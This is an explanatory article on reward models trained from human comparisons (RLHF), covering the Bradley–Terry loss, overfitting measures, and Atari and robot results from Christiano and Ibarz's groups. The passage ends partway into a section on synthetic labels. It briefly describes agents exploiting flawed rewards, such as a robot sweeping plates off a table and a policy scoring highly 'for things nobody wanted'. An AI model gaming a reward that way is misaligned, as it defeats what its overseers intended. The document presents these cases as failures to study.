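# Reward models trained on human feedback: how far a few judgments go, and why the feedback must continue

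## Why people cannot grade everything an agent does

A reward model is a neural network that predicts which behaviour people would prefer. Engineers fit it to human judgments about which of two samples of behaviour is better, then use its predictions to train another system, such as a robot controller or a chatbot. This technique is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its modern form dates from the experiments on Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Engineers need a reward model because a learning agent produces far more behaviour than anyone has time to judge.

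### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes a series of actions in an environment, and after each one it receives an observation and a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that this search has to work without an accurate description of the environment.

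In the Atari game Pong, for example, two players each move a paddle up and down and try to knock a ball past the other. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network to play Pong and six other Atari games. The network's only inputs were the pixels on the screen, the list of possible actions, the reward and a signal that the game had ended. The reward was the change in the score, so in Pong the network received +1 for winning a point, −1 for losing one, and 0 the rest of the time.

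At the start of training, every action was random. Over the first million frames, the share of random actions fell steadily to 10%, and the rest of the time the agent took whichever action its network predicted would bring the most future reward. Each new result slightly corrected those predictions. After ten million frames, this method outperformed all previous ones on six of the seven games and beat an expert human player on three. Later researchers extended the approach and, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), succeeded across 57 Atari games in 2020.

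This kind of learning takes a lot of play. A point in Pong may depend on a paddle movement made well before the ball crossed the line, and Mnih and colleagues note that in general thousands of time steps can pass between an action and the feedback on it. The agent has to try many variations before the useful actions stand out from the useless ones. In a game, this takes only computing time, because the emulator automatically produces a reward at every step, for as many million steps as the training needs.

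### Goals that have no score

Tasks outside games often have no score. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear how to write one that captures "clean". A rough substitute is easy to write but risky. If a programmer rewarded the robot for every object that left the table, the robot could earn the full reward by sweeping the plates onto the floor.

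If a person can demonstrate the task, the agent can imitate the demonstration, or researchers can infer a reward function that would explain it, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. But some behaviour is hard to demonstrate, such as how a robot with many joints and a very un-human body should move. Swarm robotics has a different version of the problem, which motivated *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012). The engineer knows what the swarm as a whole should do but not what any individual robot should do, and so can neither demonstrate the behaviour nor write a reward for it.

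In all of these cases people can still recognise a good result. Someone who can't program a backflip, or steer a simulated robot through one, can watch two attempts and say which was better. Learning from human feedback depends on people being able to judge behaviour that they can't program or demonstrate themselves.

### The arithmetic of grading by hand

The obvious plan is to put a person in the place of the score. The person watches the agent and supplies the reward.

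A modern agent takes too many actions for people to grade them all. In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, each agent trained for 50 million time steps, at 15 steps per second of play, or about 926 hours. One person watching at normal speed for 40 hours a week would need about 23 weeks to grade a single training run on a single game. The computer finished that run in about a day, so keeping pace would take about 39 people watching at all times, day and night. A second run with different settings would require the same amount of watching again. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude before deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with large neural networks) could use human judgment.

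Researchers had been working on smaller versions of this problem for years. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, a system in which a person watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. TAMER fits a model that predicts the person's approval, rather than using the key presses directly as the reward, and picks the action with the highest prediction. The agent can therefore carry on when the person stops pressing keys.

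Nine people trained agents this way to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm that Knox and Stone tried for comparison reached only about 30, after hundreds of games. But most trainers gave up by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further, while the best fully automatic methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. In the other test, the agent drove a simulated car that had to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and it acted about every 150 milliseconds. No trainer can respond to individual actions at that rate, so the software spread the feedback from each key press over the actions of the preceding fraction of a second.

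Akrour and colleagues asked for much less of the person's attention. Their agent performs a complete run of the task, and an expert says only whether it was better or worse than the best run so far. From these answers the algorithm estimates what the expert values, and uses the estimate to choose the next policy to show. About 15 rankings were enough to match inverse reinforcement learning, which had started with an expert's demonstration. But the two tasks were tiny. One was the same car-in-a-valley problem, and the other was a simulated cancer treatment in which the policy picks a drug dose each month for a year. The larger policy had 397 adjustable numbers. In both tasks, a short program stood in for the expert and ranked the runs by a fixed rule.

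In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli replaced complete runs with short excerpts, reasoning that people could assess a pair of them more easily. An excerpt lasted 10 to 20 steps in three of the four test problems and 300 steps in the fourth, balancing a bicycle, where that was still only a few seconds of riding. Later work adopted a very similar format. Here too, a program answered the questions, by comparing each excerpt with what a good hand-designed policy would have done.

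All three methods were used only on small problems, partly because each relied on a simple model that took a compact description of the situation as input, such as a car's position and speed. A few dozen such numbers can't describe an Atari screen. TAMER also needed a person to follow the action live, which is reasonable when the agent learns in minutes. This can work even with deep networks. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people each trained an agent to play the Atari game Bowling, and after 15 minutes every agent played at least as well as its trainer. But live feedback is impractical for a task that takes 926 hours to learn.

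### A loop of three processes

Christiano and colleagues kept the basic approach of Akrour's group and the short excerpts of Wilson's, and used deep neural networks for both the policy and the model of what people want. Their system runs three processes at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect as much reward as possible, but the reward at each step comes from the reward model and not from the game.
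2. The software takes pairs of clips from this behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person, who chooses the better clip.
3. A training program adjusts the reward model until its scores agree as well as possible with the choices people have made so far, using a standard formula for turning comparisons into scores.

The first process then uses the updated reward model to train the policy, and the changed policy produces new clips for people to compare.

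For Pong, contractors first played the game themselves for five minutes. They then watched pairs of clips and chose the one in which "better things happen". The instructions explained that knocking the ball past the orange paddle on the left was good and letting it past the green paddle on the right was bad, and told them to judge only what they could see in the clip. The researchers covered the on-screen score with a black rectangle because the reward model could otherwise have learned to rely on the score instead of the play. The model learned only from images of play and the human choices.

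People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. The reward model scored the rest, most of which nobody watched.

How useful this arrangement is depends partly on how much human effort it saves, because a reward model that needed a million comparisons would be little better than grading by hand. It also depends on what happens if people stop making comparisons while the policy is still training. The reward model learns from behaviour that people have compared, but the policy keeps changing, so the reward model eventually has to score behaviour unlike anything in its training data, a problem known as distribution shift. By then, the policy may be earning high scores for things nobody wanted.

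### From clips to responses

The same loop trains language models, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. The situation is the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the language model. Given "The color of the sky", the model might choose "is" and then "blue", adding each token to the text before choosing the next. Only the reward has no counterpart, because nothing in the environment scores a finished response the way a game scores a point when the ball goes past a paddle.

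A reward model scores the responses that people cannot grade themselves. To train it, people compare two responses to the same prompt instead of two clips. The reward model, usually also a language model, learns to give the preferred response a higher score, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to write responses that score well. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that developers can repeat the process, using the updated language model and additional human feedback to refine the reward model. A round is one cycle of collecting comparisons, retraining the reward model and retraining the policy. Rounds are a slower version of the continuous process in the Atari experiments.

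The Atari agents began with random play, but a language model that began with random tokens would produce gibberish, and people would learn little from comparing samples of it. Developers therefore start with a model that can already write. It has first learned to predict the next token in a very large body of text. It then goes through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate, token by token, good responses to example prompts, often written by people. Reinforcement learning takes this fine-tuned model as its first policy and trains it to produce whatever the reward model scores highly.

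Researchers use the KL distance, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, to measure how far training has moved the policy from its starting point. For each of many responses written by the trained policy, they divide the response's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the starting policy, then take the logarithm of that ratio. The KL distance is the average of these logarithms. If training has changed nothing, every ratio is 1 and the KL distance is zero. If every response the policy now writes is ten times as likely as it was at the start, the KL distance is the natural logarithm of ten, or about 2.3. (It isn't strictly a distance, because swapping the two policies generally gives a different number.) A large value means that the policy often writes things the starting model would rarely have written, which may be better or worse.

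### Where people still supply the judgments

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), developers now use reward models trained on human preferences mainly to make assistants helpful and harmless, while automatic checks on the outcome have become the main source of reward for reasoning models and agents. In mathematics and coding, these checks can use a known answer, software tests or a formal proof checker (*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, 2026). For some open-ended tasks, developers have a language model grade each response against a written list of criteria (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). But many realistic language tasks are hard to check reliably by machine, and *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) says that reliance on human feedback is growing for that reason.

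## How comparisons are turned into a reward function

The contractors in the Atari experiments only chose between clips, so the training program had to find numbers that would account for their choices. The statistical method for doing this is now called the Bradley–Terry model. According to *Bayesian Bradley-Terry Framework for Ranking Multi-Indicator Entities* (2026), Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry proposed it independently in 1952. The Elo ratings of chess players work in a similar way. The difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the probability that one will beat the other. In reward modelling, clips replace the players and a person's choice between them replaces the result of the game.

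### From two clips to a probability

The reward model that Christiano and colleagues used for Atari took four consecutive screen images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Four convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns, fed a layer of 64 units, and the network combined their outputs into a single number, the predicted reward for one time step. For the simulated robots, a smaller network with two layers of 64 units predicted the reward.

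An Atari clip lasts 25 time steps, so the network produces 25 predicted rewards for it, and the software adds them up. If the totals for two clips are $R_1$ and $R_2$, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person will prefer the first clip:

$$P_1 = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

The second form shows that the probability depends only on the gap between the totals. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Because the totals are plain sums, the formula also assumes that people don't care when in the clip something good happens.

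Suppose the reward model assigns a total reward of 1.2 to one clip of Pong and 0.2 to another. Then $e^{1.2}$ is about 3.32 and $e^{0.2}$ is about 1.22, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.22), or about 0.731.

This number needs correcting because people sometimes press the wrong key or misread a clip. Under the formula, the chance of choosing the worse clip shrinks towards zero as the gap grows, but people make some mistakes however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used the same assumption and wrote the corrected probability as $0.9P + 0.05$, which changes the 0.731 in the example to 0.708. Half of the random answers are wrong, so the assumption implies that people get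 at least 5% of even the easiest pairs wrong. In the experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, annotators mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs.

### From a choice to a correction

The training program now compares its prediction with what the person chose. It uses the cross-entropy loss, a number that is small when the model gave a high probability to the person's answer and large when it gave a low one:

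$$\text{loss} = -\mu_1 \ln P_1 - \mu_2 \ln P_2$$

Here $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the corrected probabilities for the two clips, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ record the answer. They are 1 and 0 if the person chose the first clip, 0 and 1 if the person chose the second, and one half each for a tie. If the person answered "can't tell", the software discards the pair.

The program then calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight in the network changed slightly. It uses the gradient to move all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For the two Pong clips, the results are as follows.

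| Person's answer | Loss | Effect on the gap between the totals | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clip | 0.345 | Widens it | 0.25 |
| Second clip | 1.23 | Narrows it | 0.61 |
| Tie | 0.788 | Narrows it | 0.18 |

The model expected the person to choose the first clip, so the opposite answer produces a correction more than twice as strong.

Since each total is a sum, training pushes all 25 predicted rewards in the chosen clip up equally and all 25 in the other clip down equally. A single comparison therefore can't show which moment made the clip better, but many comparisons can. Images of the ball crossing the middle of the screen appear about as often in chosen clips as in rejected ones, so the pushes on their predicted rewards roughly cancel out. Images of the ball getting past the opponent's paddle appear mostly in chosen clips, so their predicted rewards rise.

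The assumption about random answers matters most when a person contradicts a confident prediction. Suppose the gap is 10 and the person picks the clip with the lower total. Without the assumption, the loss would be 10 and the push would have a strength of almost 1, so one accidental choice could distort the model. With it, the loss is about 3 and the push has a strength of less than 0.001, so the program in effect treats the answer as a mistake.

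A tie also trains the model to give the two clips similar totals. But the loss on a tie can never fall below 0.693, so a game with many ties will have a high average loss even if the reward model is perfect. A high loss can be harmless for other reasons too. In the driving game Enduro, Ibarz and colleagues found a loss more than four times the lowest possible value. The program that stood in for a person was choosing between nearly identical clips based on a difference of a single point. The reward model missed such small differences but learned to recognise important events such as crashes, and the agent learned to play well.

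### What the comparisons leave open

Many different reward functions fit the same comparisons equally well. If the model adds 5 to the reward at every time step, the totals for two 25-step clips both rise by 125 and the difference between them stays the same. The comparisons therefore can't determine the reward's zero point.

This would matter in a game that can end, because the agent would gain by merely surviving if every step earned slightly more than zero, and by losing quickly if every step earned slightly less. Christiano and colleagues hid the ends of games from the agent and turned play into one continuous episode, because an ending would have given the agent information about the task that no person had supplied. They also normalised the rewards to an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 for Atari and 1 for the robots. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number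 doesn't change which policy is best, but Ibarz and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the scale of the reward. They repeated the normalisation every 100,000 steps.

It's harder to recover how much better one clip is than another. As Ibarz and colleagues point out, comparing clips with rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as comparing clips with rewards of 10 and 100. To learn the difference, the model needs clips with rewards in between, so that a chain of comparisons can move its estimates for the highest and lowest clips further apart.

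These sizes can change what an agent should do. Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 10 or flip a coin that gives either nothing or a larger prize. If the prize is 11, the coin flip averages 5.5 and the agent should take the 10. If the prize is 100, it should flip the coin. The outcomes have the same order in both cases, from nothing to 10 to the prize. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues conclude in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that error-free comparisons, which reveal only the order, are not enough to find the best policy where chance plays a part.

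Human error helps show the sizes of rewards, because how consistently people choose one clip over another depends on the gap in reward between them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap is 1 if people choose one clip 73% of the time, and 3 if they choose it 95% of the time. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons with this kind of error do determine the sizes of rewards, but only with unlimited data and only if people's mistakes follow the formula exactly. A few thousand labels, with most pairs shown once, fall far short of unlimited data.

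The model also assumes that a single score can explain everyone's choices. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Each preference implies a score gap of 1, so A should score 2 points above C, and people should prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they are evenly split instead, no set of scores fits all three results. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) argues that human choices will generally break this rule when people pay uneven attention to different features. The program will still produce scores, but they can reverse the ranking people would give after careful thought.

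### Why people compare instead of scoring

A person could try to show how much better one clip is than another by scoring them, for example giving one a 3 and the other a 9. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons instead because they found it much easier for people to be consistent when comparing than when scoring, especially on the robot tasks, though they give no measurements of this. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) also describes the greater ease of comparisons as an assumption behind their wide use.

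Christiano and colleagues tested whether a reward model learns better from comparisons or from numerical scores when the labels are perfect. A program either compared two clips by their true reward or reported a clip's exact total reward, which the network learned to predict. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied greatly, which made the totals hard to predict. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of label was consistently better.

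More recent results are more favorable to scores. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduces R4, a method that learns from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". A comparison carries only one bit of information, and someone who sees two bad clips can't report that both are bad. On six simulated robot tasks, with ratings from a program, R4 matched or beat three methods that learn from comparisons, even though a person would have had to watch two clips for each comparison and only one for each rating. Eight people also rated clips for R4. They used anywhere from 4 to 12 different ratings and reported a low workload, about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. But that part of the study compared R4 only with another rating method, so it doesn't show that people rate as reliably as they compare. R4 also uses only the order of the ratings, not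 the distances between them, so it is closer to learning from comparisons than it may appear.

For language models, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected both kinds of judgment on the same pairs of responses. Annotators rated each response on a five-point scale and then chose the better one. The researchers tested reward models trained on these judgments on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a model scores the better of two responses higher. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and the one trained with the standard loss on comparisons scored 91.5. A model trained first on ratings and then on comparisons, with more weight on strong preferences, scored 93.7, and a final adjustment raised this to 94.1.

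The comparisons did contain information that the ratings lacked. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The two formats can also conflict. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a long-established finding from psychology that people sometimes choose A over B but rate B higher. The choice of format now looks less important than it did in 2017, at least for language models, and there is a reasonable case for collecting both.

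### Why people watch clips instead of single frames

In another test on the robot tasks, again with a program answering, Christiano and colleagues shortened each clip to a single frame, which would be the simplest thing for a person to compare. The agents did much worse with the same number of labels, and the researchers estimated that matching the original results would have taken significantly more comparisons. Each label then covered only two time steps, instead of the 30 to 120 covered by a label on a pair of clips, depending on the task.

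With human judges, longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame, so the best length depended on how long people took to judge a clip. When clips were very short, people needed a while just to understand the situation. Beyond a certain length, the time they took grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers aimed for the shortest length at which this was true, and used clips of 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari. Contractors typically answered in three to five seconds.

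### Preventing the network from memorising the labels

The Atari reward model has more than 60,000 adjustable weights, and each comparison supplies at most one bit of information. Ibarz and colleagues first trained it on 50,000 batches of 16 pairs, drawn from only 500 labelled pairs, so they used each label about 1,600 times on average. A network trained this way can overfit, which means it memorises the labels, including the mistaken ones, and predicts new ones badly. The two Atari studies used several measures to limit overfitting.

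- They held back a fraction 1/e of the labels, or about 37%, and used these only to check the model's predictions.
- They added a penalty on large weights and adjusted it automatically. If the loss on the held-back labels rose to more than 1.5 times the training loss, the penalty increased. If it fell below 1.1 times, the penalty decreased.
- They used dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them.
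- Ibarz and colleagues added random noise to the screen images, so that the network couldn't recognise a clip by its exact pixels, and a penalty on large predicted rewards.
- Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three networks, each on a different random sample of the labels, and averaged their normalised predictions. (They also used disagreement between the networks to choose which clips to show people.)

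Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble because it slowed training and because choosing clips by disagreement had worked no better for them than choosing at random.

### Where the saving comes from

In the longest labelling schedule of Ibarz and colleagues, the agent trained for 50 million steps with 6,800 comparisons, or more than 7,000 steps per comparison. Christiano and colleagues estimated that their approach reduced human feedback overall by roughly a factor of 1,000.

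The saving in human judgments depends on generalisation. Once the network has learned which visual patterns distinguish chosen clips from rejected ones, it responds to the same patterns in unlabelled play. A point won with the ball at the top of the screen looks much like one won slightly lower down, so people don't need to judge both. The network also turns a judgment about a whole clip into a reward for each step, which guides the agent much more often than the person did.

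### The same formula for a whole response

Language-model developers use the Bradley–Terry formula with a response in place of a clip. If $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response that the person preferred and $y_l$ the one that the person rejected, the loss is:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))}}$$

Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 again give a probability of 0.731. The standard version does not account for random answers, so the loss is 0.313 if the person chose the first response, compared with 0.345 in the Atari version.

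Developers usually build the reward model by adding a small layer that outputs a single number to an existing language model. The network could produce a number after every token, but *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) explains that the standard recipe uses only the one at the final token. The policy therefore gets one score for a complete response, whereas an Atari agent gets a predicted reward at every step.

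*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which produced 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. When the researchers shuffled the comparisons from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, because each response appeared in several comparisons. They solved this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers still commonly train reward models for only one pass.

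Developers have also tried to teach these models how strong a preference is. For Llama 2, Meta added a margin term to the loss, so that a strongly preferred response had to outscore the other response by more. According to the textbook, Meta removed this term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. When Wang and colleagues tested the term, it did not change the overall score of a model trained only on comparisons, and it added 0.3 points to the score of a model first trained on ratings.

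The zero point is as arbitrary as it was for Atari. OpenAI shifted the scores so that responses written by its labellers averaged zero. Another problem is that people nearly always compare responses to the same prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that scores are comparable only between items connected by similar comparisons in the training data. If people have compared poems only with other poems, a poem with a score of 4 isn't necessarily better than a computer program with a score of 2.

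For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model partly by how often it predicts people's choices on new pairs, and not by its raw scores. OpenAI's reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by the labellers who supplied their training data and 69.6% of choices by other labellers. Two labellers agreed about 73% of the time, so the models predicted a person's choice almost as well as another person's choice would have.

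## How much was learned from a few thousand comparisons

A reward model can predict people's choices well and still be of little use for training, so researchers should judge it by whether an agent trained on its scores learns the task. This is easy to check with Atari games and simulated robots, because each comes with a true reward that researchers can hide during training and then use to grade the result.

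### Eight simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues began with eight tasks in a physics simulator. In two, the agent balanced one or two pendulums, and in a third it moved an arm towards a target. In the other five, robots of various shapes had to hop, walk, swim or run. For each task, they trained separate agents on the true reward, on 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels, and on 700 labels from people. The synthetic labels came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

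On all eight tasks, agents trained with 700 labels nearly matched the average performance of agents trained on the true reward, although their training was less stable and their results varied more. At three to five seconds per comparison, 700 labels take a person between 35 minutes and an hour.

With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than agents that received the true reward directly. This is surprising because a program produced the labels from that same reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model also rewards behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. For example, a hopping robot might be rewarded for crouching before it jumps, and so learn sooner that crouching helps.

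Human labels were between half as efficient as synthetic ones and equally efficient, depending on the task. But on Ant, a four-legged robot, human labels worked significantly better. People were asked to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guidance proved useful. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

The human results are weaker evidence than the synthetic ones. Each human result comes from a single run, while each synthetic result is an average of five. On two of the tasks, one of the researchers supplied the labels. The contractors who labelled the other six had a rule to follow. For the hopping robot, the rule was to prefer whichever clip showed more movement to the right, and to use height as a tiebreaker. The experiment shows that people can apply a simple rule consistently enough to train a robot. It is weaker evidence about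 tasks where people have to decide for themselves what good behaviour is.

### Seven Atari games

The Atari games were harder, partly because the reward model had to work from images of the screen. People made 5,500 comparisons per game. The table shows how agents did with synthetic labels, using rounded scores that Ibarz and colleagues later published for six of the seven games.

| Game | Score with 3,300 labels | Score with 5,500 labels | Compared with training on the true score |
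|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20 | 20 | Equal or close |
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | Equal or close |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | Close in the end, but slower |
| Q*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | Close in the end, but slower |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | Never equal |
| Space Invaders | – | – | Never equal |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | Both struggled |

A Pong game ends when one player reaches 21 points, so an average margin of 20 is almost perfect. Christiano and colleagues report that their Breakout agents scored about 20 points, or 50 with enough labels, which was much better than random play but far below agents trained on the game's actual score. In Space Invaders, the agents often cleared the first level.

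On most games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse. Often they were about as useful as 40% fewer synthetic labels, so 5,500 human labels would be equivalent to 3,300 synthetic ones. The researchers suggest this may be because people made mistakes and different contractors working on the same run sometimes disagreed. People also labeled at an uneven pace, so many of the labels could come from one narrow stretch of the agent's development.

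Q*bert and Enduro were exceptions, in opposite directions. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colour. The agent with human labels never learned to clear the first level, possibly because clips of this game under two seconds long are confusing and hard to judge.

In Enduro, the player has to overtake other cars. An agent that drives at random rarely manages this, so it learns little from the score or from labels that a program bases on the score. People preferred clips that showed any progress towards passing a car. The agent trained on their preferences outperformed one trained on the score with the same learning algorithm, and did about as well as agents that use DQN, a different algorithm.

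### A backflip, and what it cost

These tests all used tasks that already had a score. To show that the method also works without one, Christiano and colleagues taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips. The researchers made 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. With 800 comparisons, a two-legged robot learned to run forward on one leg. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with other cars. It could not have learned this from the game's own score, which rewards overtaking. The agent stayed almost exactly level for much of the time, but changes in the background disrupted this. The evidence for these three behaviours is video, since there was no true reward to measure them against.

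The researchers also estimated the cost of an Atari run. About 5,000 labels took roughly five hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than a cent each. Renting a computer for the day of training cost about $25. They concluded that further reductions in labelling would bring diminishing returns. Even free labels would have lowered the total only from $61 to $25.

That conclusion depends on cheap labour and easy comparisons. Comparing two Pong clips takes a few seconds and no expertise, but comparing two long technical documents could take an expert an hour.

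### Adding demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues tried to get more from each hour of human time by combining comparisons with demonstrations. They used nine Atari games. Six came from the earlier study, and they chose the other three (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye) because an agent has to explore a lot before it finds any reward. An expert game tester had recorded three to nine games of each. At 15 steps per second, the recordings range from 12 minutes of play for Breakout to 84 minutes for Q*bert.

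The agent first learned to imitate the tester. It then trained on rewards from the reward model, while a second term in its training objective continued to favour the tester's actions in the situations the tester had faced. In some runs the software also created labels automatically by pairing clips of the agent's early play with clips of the tester and marking the tester's clip as better. This added 1,000 labels to the longest schedule.

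The researchers compared four labelling schedules, with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels. Most of these labels were synthetic. Even with 1,133 labels, training on both comparisons and demonstrations beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games.

Demonstrations helped most in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert. Without them, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, however many labels it received, because people can only compare what the agent does. If it wanders around the first room without reaching anything valuable, every clip looks much the same, and most answers are ties. An agent that starts by imitating an expert gets further into the game, so its clips contain successes and failures worth comparing. In Q*bert, the agent played better with demonstrations and 1,133 labels than with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations,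 typically a single game, was enough for a significant improvement.

Demonstrations also carry more information per hour. Someone who labels 750 pairs in an hour makes 750 choices, nearly all between two clips, while someone who plays for an hour at 15 steps per second makes 54,000, each from 18 possible actions. Many of the player's choices are predictable from the one before, but the difference is still large. Ibarz and colleagues found that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

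The benefit did not extend to every game. In Enduro the tester played relatively poorly, and imitation held the agent back. In Breakout, strong players dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it. The tester never did this, and labels that automatically favoured the tester's clips made the agent worse. In Private Eye, by contrast, comparisons badly damaged what the agent had learned from imitation unless the automatic labels were included.

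The next table compares agents trained on demonstrations, 6,800 synthetic labels and the automatic labels with agents trained on the demonstrations and the true score. It also gives the tester's average.

| Game | Learned reward | True score | Tester's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 16,204 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 38 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 641 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
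| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | −8 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 74,374 |

The learned reward produced higher scores than the true reward in Pong and Private Eye. It reached between 60% and 80% of the true reward's score in Beamrider, Enduro, Montezuma's Revenge and Q*bert, and a third or less in Hero, Breakout and Seaquest.

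Ibarz and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair to their method because the other agent saw the true reward at every step, while theirs had labels on less than 1% of its play. They say the other agent would have done very poorly if it had seen the true reward on only 1% of steps. This is a reasonable point about how efficiently each agent uses information, but someone deciding whether comparisons can replace a score would also want to know how much performance they would lose. In several games, the agent trained without the score lost most of the performance.

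In Seaquest, for example, the player's submarine has to surface for air, and surfacing with a full load of rescued divers earns a large reward. The agent never learned to surface, because running out of air brought only a small penalty, which it could more than make up by spending the extra time shooting. The comparisons also didn't show how much more the divers were worth than the targets.

### How large the saving was

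The longest schedule used by Ibarz and colleagues had 6,800 labels. Each label covers two 25-step clips, so people or the program judged at most 340,000 steps (6,800 × 2 × 25), or 0.68% of the 50 million steps the agent trained for.

Labelling takes about a hundredth of the time needed to watch the agent's whole run. At 750 labels an hour, 6,800 labels take about nine hours, while watching the run at normal speed would take about 930. The factor of 1,000 that Christiano and colleagues estimated is closer to the saving in the number of judgments, since there was one comparison for about every 7,400 steps. The saving in time is smaller because each comparison takes a person nearly five seconds, during which an agent playing at normal speed would take about 70 steps.

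The choice of unit also matters when comparing methods. Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, whose expert ranked complete runs, but needed less than ten times as much human time. For this reason, *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) compares two kinds of feedback by measured time. Comparisons took longer to give than sparse labels, but 20 minutes of comparisons produced considerably better agents than 20 minutes of sparse labels.

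The comparisons didn't reduce how much the agent had to play. It still needed 50 million steps, and in Seaquest and Q*bert it learned more slowly than an agent trained on the true score. This hardly matters in a simulator, which runs much faster than real time, but a physical robot can't be sped up in the same way and would have to run day and night for more than five weeks to take as many steps.

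The number of labels also explains only part of an agent's performance. When Ibarz and colleagues trained agents without demonstrations, they used DQN instead of the 2017 algorithm. With broadly similar numbers of labels, their agents scored higher than the 2017 agents in Enduro (1,600 versus 0) and Breakout (100 versus 20), but lower in Beamrider (3,000 versus 10,000). In Beamrider and Q*bert, their agents did better with 3,400 labels than with 6,800.

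### Labels from people and labels from programs

Most of these results come from synthetic labels, which are free and instant, so it is practical to repeat an experiment several times. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most research on human preferences in robotics still uses a program in place of people because of the cost.

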